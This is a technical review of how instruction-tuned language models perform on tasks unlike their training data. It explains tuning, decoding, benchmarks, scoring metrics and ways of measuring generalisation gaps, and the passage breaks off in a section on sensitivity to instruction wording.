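# How instruction-following language models perform on tasks unlike their training data, and whether inference-time methods help

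## Instruction tuning, next-token choice and the measures used

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, it can continue a document but has no particular tendency to do what someone asks. Instruction tuning gives it that tendency by training it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. The tuned model can carry out many tasks that were not in its examples, though usually less well than tasks that were. Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar constraints on the form of the answer cause similar drops in performance. Researchers call such a difference between training and test data a distribution shift.

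Why do models score lower on unfamiliar tasks, and can inference-time methods recover the loss? These methods change how people run the finished model, and they are attractive because they don't require retraining it. In their survey *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sort them into prompting, changes to the model's internals, and decoding, the step that turns the model's output scores into text.

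### How a pretrained model learns to follow instructions

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical training example. The instruction is to decide whether some statements about an event are cause and effect, and to answer "True" or "False". The two input statements are that a tornado damaged the city and that many people lost their homes. The response is "True".

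Training software joins the instruction and the input into one text, runs the model on it, and adjusts the model's weights so that the response becomes more probable. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If I is the instruction, x the input and y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the response, training reduces the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | I, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

summed over the tokens of the response. Suppose "True" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.9 it would be 0.11. Repeated over many thousands of examples, these small corrections produce a model that treats an instruction as something to carry out.

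In the early studies of this subject, training often stopped after supervised tuning on paired examples, but current practice adds further stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard pipeline that starts with supervised tuning. A reward model then learns to predict which of several responses people prefer, and the language model trains against that reward. The open model *Olmo 3* (2025) follows supervised tuning with preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage includes prompts with formal constraints, and short programs check whether the answer obeys them. A finding about a 2022 model trained only on paired examples may therefore not carry over to a 2026 model whose training rewarded the behaviour being studied.

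### How the model chooses its words

At every step the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, normally 1. Imagine a vocabulary of just three tokens, with the model about to answer the tornado question:

| Token | Logit | Probability at τ = 0.5 | At τ = 1 | At τ = 2 |
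|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| False | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it outputs "True" in every column. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at τ = 1 it would output "False" about one time in four. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution and lowering it sharpens it, and software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding. Two common variants of sampling discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. With k = 2 or p = 0.9, both would discard "Yes" and rescale "True" to 0.731 and "False" to 0.269.

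Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three logits changes nothing. A method that edits logits can change a greedy choice only by changing which token has the highest logit. To change "True" to "False" here, the edit would have to raise the logit for "False" by more than 1 relative to the logit for "True". A smaller edit would change the probabilities but not the output.

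Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete response because it picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of what can follow. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a response with probability 0.30, although the best response starting with B has probability 0.36.

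Greedy decoding is the usual setting in this literature. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, mostly used it to test their method, which subtracts the logits a model produces under a distorted instruction from those it produces under the real one. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) likewise gives temperature 0 without sampling as the default for IFEval, which tests whether answers meet stated constraints. This setting removes random sampling variation from comparisons, but it gives each model only one attempt per question and doesn't show what else the model might have written.

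### The main datasets

Super-NaturalInstructions (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 1,616 language tasks of 76 types. Eighty-eight contributors supplied a definition for each task, averaging 57 words, along with examples of right and wrong answers. Researchers trained the Tk-Instruct models, which come up often in work on inference-time methods, on part of this collection and keep other parts for testing.

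Unnatural Instructions is a dataset written mostly by a language model. Honovich and colleagues showed OpenAI's text-davinci-002 three examples at a time and had it write a fourth. Starting from 15 hand-made examples, they obtained 68,478 new ones, and automatic rewording brought the total to 240,670. They checked 200 by hand and found 113 fully correct, while 43 had a wrong output. These errors may do little harm in training, but they matter more in testing, because a model loses points for disagreeing with a wrong reference answer. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 of these examples as a test set.

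The model T0 learned from a pool of prompts called P3. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers for templates that turn labelled datasets into plain questions, and collected 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One template asks whether the second of two sentences is true if the first is, and replaces the numerical label with "yes", "maybe" or "no".

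In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instructions with responses. They generated this data with text-davinci-003 from 175 human-written seed examples, for less than $500. The tuned model picked up text-davinci-003's style as well as its content, and its answers tend to be shorter than ChatGPT's.

IFEval (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*) is purely a test, with 541 prompts built from 25 constraint templates, such as a minimum word count, no commas, all lowercase, or the whole output in the JSON data format. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFBench, a newer, harder test of the same kind with 58 types of constraint.

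### Scoring against a reference answer

Exact match scores a response 1 if it is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It suits classification tasks with a fixed set of labels, but on other tasks it can mark correct answers wrong. In an example from *SanSi* (2026), the reply "Dr. Socrates (1935)" scores 0 because the reference is "Dr. Socrates". One training reward tested there made a model's replies about twice as long. Exact match fell from 32.5 to 9.6, while the share of replies that a grader accepted as correct went from 37.0% to 37.5%.

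Rouge-L gives partial credit. Lin, in *ROUGE*, a 2004 software package for scoring summaries, based it on the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Let LCS be its length, m the number of words in the reference and n the number in the response. Then

R = LCS / m,  P = LCS / n,  F = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is recall, P is precision, and F weighs the two equally. (Lin's general formula has a parameter for weighing them differently.) Take Lin's reference sentence, "police killed the gunman". The response "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" reverses who killed whom and still scores 0.5.

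Length distorts the score even more than that. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* came out, and the reference answer is "January 1813". A model replies, "*Pride and Prejudice* first came out in January 1813." Recall is perfect, but only two of the nine words match, so precision is 2/9 and F is 0.36. A model that wrongly replies "January 1831" gets one of two words right and scores higher, at 0.50.

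Instruction-tuned models tend to answer in full sentences. *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in two families of open models, Qwen and Gemma, and therefore uses recall, which doesn't penalize extra words, as its main measure of word overlap. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared Rouge-L, with a pass mark of 0.3, against human judgments of 200 answers to factual questions. Rouge-L's agreement score with the human judgments was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included cases where Rouge-L and the model judge disagreed, so Rouge-L probably agrees with people more closely on ordinary answers.

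Rouge-L is a defensible measure when averaged over many tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare model outputs with the reference answers, and across several systems the human ratings and the Rouge-L scores correlated at 0.998. A measure that ranks whole systems well can still misjudge single answers. It is also less reliable for judging an inference-time method that gains only a point or two, because the method may simply have made the replies shorter. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that some of the apparent benefit of worked examples in the prompt may similarly come from matching the reference format.

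Wang, Mishra and colleagues warn that a system can also score high on rewriting and error correction by returning its input unchanged. This may help explain why the unmodified models tested by Kim and colleagues scored 82 to 87 on grammar correction but averaged 41 to 48 overall. For 58 classification tasks, Kim and colleagues added two measures that separate a reply's form from its content. Label adherence measures whether the reply is one of the permitted labels, even if it is the wrong one. Label coherence measures whether the reply means the same as the correct label, so "Correct" counts as a match for "True".

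### Checking constraints with a program

IFEval scores responses without reference answers. A short program checks whether a response meets each constraint, and instruction-level accuracy is the share of constraints met. Prompt-level accuracy is stricter: it is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint. If two prompts have two constraints each and a model meets three of the four, it scores 75% at the instruction level and 50% at the prompt level.

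Both figures come in a strict and a loose version. Strict accuracy checks the response as it stands, so it can fail an answer on a technicality. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an email must end with a set phrase, and the model supplies the phrase in bold, but the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives another example, in which a correct block of JSON fails because it follows a line like "Sure, here is the answer:". Loose accuracy therefore tries three edits, which remove the asterisks, the first line or the last line. All combinations of these edits, plus the unedited response, make eight versions, and the constraint passes if any of them passes. This leads to some false passes. For example, a response that exceeds a word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

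In 2023, Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy on IFEval at 76.9% under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. More recently, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) lists 94.0% on IFEval for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Even a perfect score would not show that a model's responses are good, because the scoring programs check only the stated constraints. If a prompt asks for an essay of a certain length without commas, a badly reasoned essay that meets both requirements passes.

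### Scoring with a judge model

When no program can check a requirement, researchers give the instruction and the response to a second language model to judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score one constraint at a time. Agreement was 0.82 and 0.83 between the model and two human experts, and 0.94 between the experts.

Judges do worse at deciding whether a response followed the instruction at all. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the judge's agreement with human raters was adequate for fluency and weaker for instruction following. Much of the difference came from 176 cases that the judge rated higher than the human raters did. Typically, the prompt said "Explain a belief" and the text defined what a belief is, which the judge, unlike the human raters, counted as following the instruction. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) tested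 judges on each constraint separately and found that a good overall score can hide large differences in reliability between types of constraint. Judges avoid Rouge-L's problem with wordy answers, but they can rate text too highly when it merely stays on topic.

### A higher score and a narrower gap

An inference-time method may raise a model's score on unfamiliar tasks without reducing the disadvantage caused by their unfamiliarity. Measuring that disadvantage requires a comparison with a model trained on the same tasks, which Wang, Mishra and colleagues provide. Their 11-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model scored 62.0 Rouge-L on 119 English tasks absent from its training. A model of the same size that they trained directly on those tasks, with 1,000 labelled examples of each, scored 74.3. The difference of 12.3 points is the generalisation gap.

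Suppose a decoding method raises Tk-Instruct's score by three points, to 65. If the directly trained model also gains three points, the gap stays at 12.3, and the method is a general improvement that also helps on unfamiliar tasks. That may still be useful. If the directly trained model stays at 74.3, the gap shrinks to 9.3, and the method has recovered some of the performance lost to the shift.

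Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, made this distinction across more than 350 models. They plotted each model's score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, against its average on 15 other question sets. Most models lay near a common trend, in which a higher SQuAD score came with a predictably higher average on the other sets. They define effective robustness as performance on the other sets beyond what the trend for fully fine-tuned models predicts. Training techniques designed to make models robust gave no noticeable gain in effective robustness, while models given only a prompt, with or without a few examples, lay above the trend. But the best fine-tuned model did about as well on the other sets as the best prompted one and beat it by more than 10 points on SQuAD, so its wider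 gap between SQuAD and the other sets did not mean it was worse on them.

Reports on inference-time methods often give scores only for unfamiliar tasks. For example, Kim and colleagues' method raised the Rouge-L score of a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct model from 45.36 to 46.69 on tasks held out from its training. The same comparison on tasks the model was trained on would be needed to show whether the 1.33-point gain narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

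## How evaluation across datasets is designed

To compare performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, researchers need to know how the unfamiliar tasks differ from the training data. The task itself, the wording of the instruction, the prompt format, the subject domain and the set of permitted answers may each differ between training and test, and often several of them change together.

COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect, illustrates how much can vary while the task stays the same. One question has the premise that a terrorist set off a bomb, and asks whether the bomb then exploded or was deactivated. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, list the forms it takes in four collections of training tasks:

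| Collection | Instruction | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A full definition of the task and the input format | Numbered (1) and (2) | 1 |
| PromptSource, the source of T0's templates | A short request to choose the more plausible alternative | A list with dashes | The bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | The question "What is the effect?" | A list headed "OPTIONS" | The bomb exploded. |
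| CrossFit | None | Lettered (A) and (B) | The bomb exploded. |

A model trained on the last three collections might answer the question correctly with "The bomb exploded." It would still score 0 under exact match with the first collection's reference answer, "1".

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let x be an input and y its correct output. The distribution of a dataset then has two factors:

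p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new data, classifies shifts between training and test data by which factor changes. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relation between input and output, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a model might learn to recognise favourable reviews from existing products and then be used on reviews of newly released ones, where the vocabulary is new but what counts as favourable is unchanged.

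In a concept shift, which the review calls label shift, the correct output for the same input changes. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but a compliment about mascara. No model can get both right from those three words alone. Adding the missing information to the input, such as which product is being described, solves this. The two cases then have different inputs, so the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

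When the input includes an instruction, a new task is just a new kind of input, so researchers can fairly test a model on it without further training. But the test is fair only to the extent that the instruction specifies the correct output. For example, two datasets might both ask for a summary without giving a length, while the reference summaries are one sentence long in one dataset and three paragraphs long in the other. The same input then has different correct outputs, and a model trained on the first dataset will lose points on the second for not following a convention it had no way of knowing. Unstated conventions like this probably explain some of the drop in scores between datasets.

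The review also found many studies that assume a shift between training and test data without checking for one. Sometimes they can't check, because the model's developer hasn't released the training data.

### From new examples to a new dataset

The easiest test uses new examples of a task in the training data. Harder tests use new tasks of a familiar type, then types of task that are not in the training data, and finally a dataset that other people built separately.

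Iyer and colleagues tested the first three levels in one study. They merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories and tuned Meta's OPT models on 1,545 of those tasks. They held out part of some categories, such as question answering, by training on some datasets and testing on others. They held out other categories entirely, including word analogies and grammar correction.

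The level tested can change the conclusion. When Iyer and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024, scores rose on new tasks and new categories but stayed flat on new examples of familiar tasks. Testing only at that last, mildest level would have suggested that adding training tasks makes no difference.

The standard split of Super-NaturalInstructions is at the third level. Wang, Mishra and colleagues set aside 12 categories for testing, which contain 119 English tasks and 35 in other languages, and sampled at most 100 examples of each task. They excluded from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 English training tasks. The exclusion matters because one set of passages can supply both a question-answering task and a question-writing task, so training on the second would reveal material from the first.

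Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, compared four ways of choosing the training data for the same test. Their dataset, HEAP, has 229,104 pairs of texts, each with a human judgment of which is better. Its 22 tasks each combine a source dataset with a criterion, such as whether an answer is grammatical or a reply to hate speech is offensive. They trained BART, a small model of 140 million parameters, to give the better text a higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so guessing gets 50%.

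| Setup | Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 50.6 |
| Single-task | The target task only | 63.2 |
| Multi-task | All 22 tasks | 68.8 |
| Cross-task | The 21 other tasks | 54.9 |
| Cross-cluster | Only those other tasks that resemble the target | Depends on the cluster |

Without examples of the target task, most of the benefit of training disappeared. Restricting the training data to similar tasks sometimes recovered some of it. For hate speech tasks, training only on the others in the cluster gave an average accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 56.4% after training on all other tasks. In a cluster of tasks requiring close reading of a context, the same restriction lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 50.0%. Those tasks ranged from judging advice to commonsense reasoning, so they may have had little in common besides being difficult.

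HEAP's cross-task setup is less strict than the Super-NaturalInstructions split because it removes the target task from the training data but keeps other tasks from the same source. For example, when the target task is to judge whether answers about short stories are grammatical, the training data still includes judgments of whether answers about those stories are valid.

At the fourth level, the instructions, format and reference answers can all differ at once. Kim and colleagues tested at this level by taking models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions and evaluating them on Unnatural Instructions. Wang, Mishra and colleagues instead used Super-NaturalInstructions as the test and evaluated T0 on it. The 11-billion-parameter T0 scored 32.3 Rouge-L, about half of Tk-Instruct's score and only slightly above the 30.2 of T5, the untuned model both are based on. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect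 that T0 scored low because the prompts it learned from were too different in style from the test's instructions.

Separately built datasets can overlap. Iyer and colleagues found SQuAD in almost all of the collections they merged. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) reports that Flan V2, a successor to FLAN, includes most of the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. A model trained on Flan V2 and tested on Super-NaturalInstructions may therefore face mostly familiar tasks in unfamiliar wording.

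### Three ways to calculate the gap

Let S(A, B) be the score of a model trained on data A and tested on data B. The simplest measure is how far the score falls when the same model moves from familiar to unfamiliar tests:

absolute gap = S(A, A) − S(A, B)

The 12.3-point gap for Tk-Instruct came instead from a comparison with a second model, trained on data that matches the test:

matched gap = S(B, B) − S(A, B)

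The two can disagree even about whether there is a gap. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter Tk-Instruct on different forms of prompt and tested each version on every form. These are some of the Rouge-L scores:

| Trained on | Tested on definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
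| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained on definitions alone scores 45.0 when the test prompts contain only definitions and 46.4 when they also contain examples, so the absolute gap is −1.4. The model trained on both scores 54.3 on the prompts with examples, which gives a matched gap of 7.9. The absolute gap hides the loss from the unfamiliar format because the examples make the test easier. A harder test creates an absolute gap even where the shift does no damage.

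*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, favours comparing a model with a reference model on the same test data. The reference model can be trained only on data like the test data, or on a mixture of that data and the original training data. The mixture is more practical because it needs fewer labelled examples of the test kind. The fallback is the absolute gap, which is the difference between one model's scores on test data like its training data and test data unlike it. It is suited to cases where the two test sets should be about equally hard, as when a benchmark has many domains and assigns them to training or test at random.

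The choice between the two references can change the result considerably. In HEAP, the average matched gap is 8.4 points relative to the single-task model and 14.0 relative to the multi-task model. The dataset for one task, judging whether an answer is valid, has only 598 pairs in total. On this task, the single-task model scored 44.4%, below chance, while the cross-task model scored 58.9%. The matched gap of −14.5 reflects a badly trained reference and is not evidence of good generalisation.

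For an inference-time method, the natural next question is how much of the gap it recovers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a ratio for this that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for large models trained on the labels of small ones. Let M(A, B) be the score of the model trained on A with the method switched on. Adapted to instruction tuning, the ratio is

share recovered = [M(A, B) − S(A, B)] / [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

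A method that adds 3 points to Tk-Instruct's score recovers 24% of its gap. A second ratio also takes into account what the matched model gains:

share closed = 1 − [M(B, B) − M(A, B)] / [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]

For Tk-Instruct, this is 0 if the matched model gains the same 3 points and 24% if it gains nothing.

Both ratios become unstable when the gap is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) measured the gap between a weak model and its ceiling at 8.2 points on 500 mathematics problems and 10.8 points on a set about ten times larger. A gain of 4 points would be 49% of the first gap and 37% of the second. Reporting the scores along with the ratio is therefore safer.

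All of these calculations assume that the compared models share a base model and size. Otherwise, differences in pretraining are counted as effects of the instruction data. Wang, Ivison and colleagues tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture, and average scores ranged from 22.2 for OPT to 45.7 for LLaMA-2. Using the tuned LLaMA-2 as the reference for the tuned OPT would produce a gap of 23.5 points, even though their tuning data was identical. Scores also rose with size, and the average for the original LLaMA went from 38.3 at 7 billion parameters to 56.7 at 65 billion. In the share formulas, a mismatch in base model or size also distorts the denominator.

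The absolute gap is calculated from one model, but comparing the gaps of two models can be misleading. A stronger base model may have a smaller gap simply because it learned more about the test tasks in pretraining.

### The train-by-test matrix

With several datasets, researchers can train one model on each, starting from the same base, and run every model on every test. The table of prompt forms above is a small matrix of this kind. Wang, Ivison and colleagues made a larger one by tuning LLaMA 13B on 12 instruction datasets separately, and on mixtures of them. Here are some of their results:

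| Training data | MMLU | GSM | TyDiQA | Codex-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| CoT (worked reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT (shared chatbot conversations) | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
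| Mixture of seven datasets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM has school mathematics problems, TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, and Codex-Eval has programming problems. AlpacaEval measures the percentage of open-ended requests on which GPT-4, as judge, preferred the model's response to one from text-davinci-003.

Scores are most informative when compared within a column, where the test, base model and model size are constant. GSM scores ranged from 4.0 to 40.0 depending on the training data. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions put the model well below its untuned score on GSM but gave it the best TyDiQA score in the table. A study that used only one of these tests could have reported either a large benefit or serious damage from the same training, depending on the test.

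Comparisons along a row mix the effect of training with the difficulty of the tests. This matrix also has no diagonal because the tests aren't held-out parts of the 12 datasets. Readers can use it to rank the training sets on each test, but measuring a matched gap would require additional models trained for those tests.

### Other explanations for a gap, and how to control for them

A matched reference accounts for a harder test set, but detecting contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, requires a search. Iyer and colleagues looked for shared sequences of 13 tokens and inspected by hand the pairs of training and test tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped, about 14,000 pairs in all. Where training on one task could unfairly help with the other, they removed one of them.

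A search like this can miss paraphrases, and it covers only the tuning data. If the test was in the pretraining text, two models with the same base share the advantage, but the leak may still make the gap look smaller than it is. Outsiders can't check the training data of closed models. Wang, Mishra and colleagues, for example, could not tell whether the training data of OpenAI's InstructGPT overlapped with their test tasks.

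The measure may favour the style of one dataset. In the matrix above, the AlpacaEval win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. Responses average 358 tokens in ShareGPT and 39 in Super-NaturalInstructions, so models trained on them learn to write responses of very different lengths. Wang, Ivison and colleagues doubt that word count alone explains GPT-4's preferences, but they also found that those preferences can conflict with human judgment. GPT-4 preferred a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the seven-dataset mixture to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, whereas human raters found the larger model's responses acceptable more often. Using several kinds of measure makes such conflicts easier to notice.

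On tasks with fixed labels, researchers can remove the effect of format by restricting a model's output to the permitted labels. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) did this with T0 on classification tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. Without the restriction, only 65% of T0's replies were permitted labels, and its exact-match score was 34.0. With it, the score rose to 51.3, above the 47.1 of a small, lightly trained Tk-Instruct under the same restriction. Much of T0's weakness on these tasks therefore came from format. They also calculated that random guessing among the permitted labels scores 42.7, so a model can gain a great deal over an untuned one just by learning which answers are allowed.

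The choice of prompt template can also bias a comparison, because a single template may suit one model better than the others. Iyer and colleagues kept every available template for their final test tasks, and in training they varied the marker between the prompt and the answer. They also adjusted each collection's share of the training examples. Sampling in proportion to size would have taken 71% of the examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and 5% from FLAN. When they changed these shares to 25% and 35%, the model's score on FLAN's held-out categories, without worked examples, rose from 79.2 to 86.8. The categories were still new to the model, so greater familiarity with FLAN's format probably accounts for part of the gain.

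Many inference-time methods have a setting for how strongly to intervene. If researchers try ten strengths on the test set and report the best, they will usually find some gain even if the method does nothing. Iyer and colleagues avoided this by choosing their training settings on 35 separate validation tasks. Mehri and Shwartz chose the wording of each HEAP instruction by its accuracy on validation examples of the target task. Even in the cross-task setup, they list a different learning rate and training length for many of the targets. The model never trained on the target task, but labelled examples of it still influenced the result, so the cross-task average of 54.9% may be somewhat inflated.

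A difference between two single runs may be due to chance. Mehri and Shwartz trained each model five times with different random seeds. On one task, judging whether a question is answerable, the single-task accuracy was 59.0% with a spread of 14.6 points. Small test sets add further uncertainty. The smallest HEAP tasks have about 60 test pairs, and an accuracy of 60% on 60 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±12 points. Greedy decoding removes neither source of error. For a gain of one or two points, the most useful figure is a confidence interval for the difference between the methods. Researchers can compute it by repeatedly resampling whole test tasks, since scores on examples from the same task tend to be correlated.

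### Can the distance between prompts predict the loss?

The level of a split only roughly indicates how much its training and test data differ. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured the difference directly and compared it with the loss in performance. They used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models, and kept 479,000 English opening prompts with their responses. They divided these by date, type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) and location, which gave 192 pairings of training and test data.

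For each pairing of training and test data, Seegmiller and Preum tuned two models from the same base on equal amounts of data. They tuned one on the shifted data and the other, which they call the oracle, on data that matched the test. GPT-4o then compared the two models' responses to 100 test prompts. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. They repeated this procedure with three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

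Their main distance measure is MAUVE. It represents each prompt as a vector taken from the language model's internal activations, groups similar vectors, and compares how often the two sets of prompts fall into each group. The score is near 1 when the sets are almost indistinguishable and near 0 when they barely overlap. Three other measures are the number of shared word sequences (BLEU), how typical the new prompts are of the old set (Δ-score), and how improbable the new prompts are under the tuned model (perplexity).

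| Training and test prompts differ in | MAUVE | Loss rate against oracle | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Given the number of ties in the comparison by date, two equally good models would each lose about 41% of the time, so a loss rate of 44% is a small deficit. The paper's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73%, comes mostly from the other two comparisons.

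Within each comparison, larger distances tended to go with larger losses. As the time between training and test prompts grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. Prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two locations, with a MAUVE of 0.54, and the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost to California's oracle 77% of the time instead of the usual 88%. Seegmiller and Preum call these patterns correlations but give no coefficient, so it's unclear how accurately distance would predict the loss for a new pairing.

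The prediction fails between comparisons. By all four measures, prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different dates, yet the loss rate was twice as high across user types as across dates. The design may partly explain this. In the comparison by date, the oracle trained on everything up to the test period and the other model trained on everything up to some earlier point, so their data came largely from the same months. In the comparisons by user and location, the oracle trained only on the test group. The date design resembles the mixed reference in *WILDS*, while the user and location design resembles the reference trained only on test-like data.

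That still leaves a loss rate of 87% between groups whose prompts are fairly similar. The responses may explain some of it, because they came from several OpenAI models. If different groups used different ones, the tuned models learned to imitate different styles of answer, and a distance calculated from prompts alone doesn't measure this difference. Language may also have affected the comparison by location, since one of the Paris prompts that Seegmiller and Preum reproduce is in French despite the English filter. Seegmiller and Preum measured distances between 72 random pairs of samples but trained no models on them. A loss rate for such pairs would show how much of the 87% arises without any shift in the prompts.

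## Why models trained on one instruction dataset do worse on others

A model can do worse on a new dataset for several reasons at once. It may have learned the old dataset's answer format or become used to its wording. Its training tasks may not have taught the skills that the new tasks need, or tuning may have weakened skills it already had. The two datasets may also differ in ways that aren't visible in their text. Experiments on these explanations usually change more than one thing, so most of the results fit more than one explanation.

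### Learning the answer format

Kung and Peng tested how much of an instruction a model needs in training. They removed almost everything from the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions, then tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on the dataset. In one task, the model has to decide which of two sentences makes a story implausible and answer 1 or 2. They reduced that definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without a fixed set of labels, they deleted the definition. They used the stripped definitions in testing as well.

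Models trained on stripped definitions scored almost the same as models trained on full definitions, with 10 to 800 training examples per task. The result was similar for LLaMA 7B. Its exact match on classification tasks was 59.2 with full definitions and 56.6 with stripped ones, and its Rouge-L on the other tasks was 48.8 with full definitions and 45.8 with stripped ones.

In a second experiment, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but trained on prompts whose worked example had the right form but the wrong answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, the wrong answers made almost no difference to scores on new tasks. With 200, correct worked examples gave a slight advantage.

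Untuned T5 replied with a permitted label 27% of the time and scored 12.8 on exact match. Tuning on one example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43. The guessing baseline is 42.7, so nearly all of the gain in exact match could come from learning the answer format. With 200 examples per task, the score reached 52, about nine points above guessing.

But neither experiment removed all information about the task. The prompts with stripped definitions still had two correct worked examples, and the prompts with misleading examples still had the full definition. A model could have learned the task from whichever part remained. Misleading examples in the test prompts lowered scores, most of all on analogies such as "soda : can, water : ?", so the tuned models were using the examples for more than their format. Definitions can matter too, since Alpaca's Rouge-L on tasks without fixed labels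 fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when Kung and Peng tested it with stripped definitions.

### Dependence on familiar wording

On Super-NaturalInstructions, T0 scored barely above untuned T5 and less than four points above the 28.5 achieved by copying the answer from a worked example in the prompt. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that T0 did poorly because the prompts were written in a different style from those it was trained on. T0's training instructions average about 25 words, less than half the length of the task definitions in the test.

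Answer format explains much of this result. When Kung and Peng restricted answers to the permitted labels, T0's overall Rouge-L rose from 32.3 to 40.7, while a small Tk-Instruct model's rose only from 45.3 to 45.9. This shrank the gap between the two from 13.1 points to 5.2. The remaining gap comes from tasks without fixed labels, where T0 scored 27.4 and Tk-Instruct 42.2. Unfamiliar wording, unfamiliar output conventions and missing skills could all contribute to the gap on those tasks.

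Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, took format out of the comparison. They had 36 graduate students write new instructions for MMLU and for 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. They compared these with suitable instructions from each model's own training data. Instead of letting the model write freely, they took whichever permitted answer had the highest score, so a reply in the wrong format was impossible. These are the average accuracies:

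| Model | Familiar wording | New wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3 | 54.2 | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4 | 59.2 | 2.2 |
| T0++ 11B (T0 with more training data) | 52.6 | 49.8 | 2.8 |
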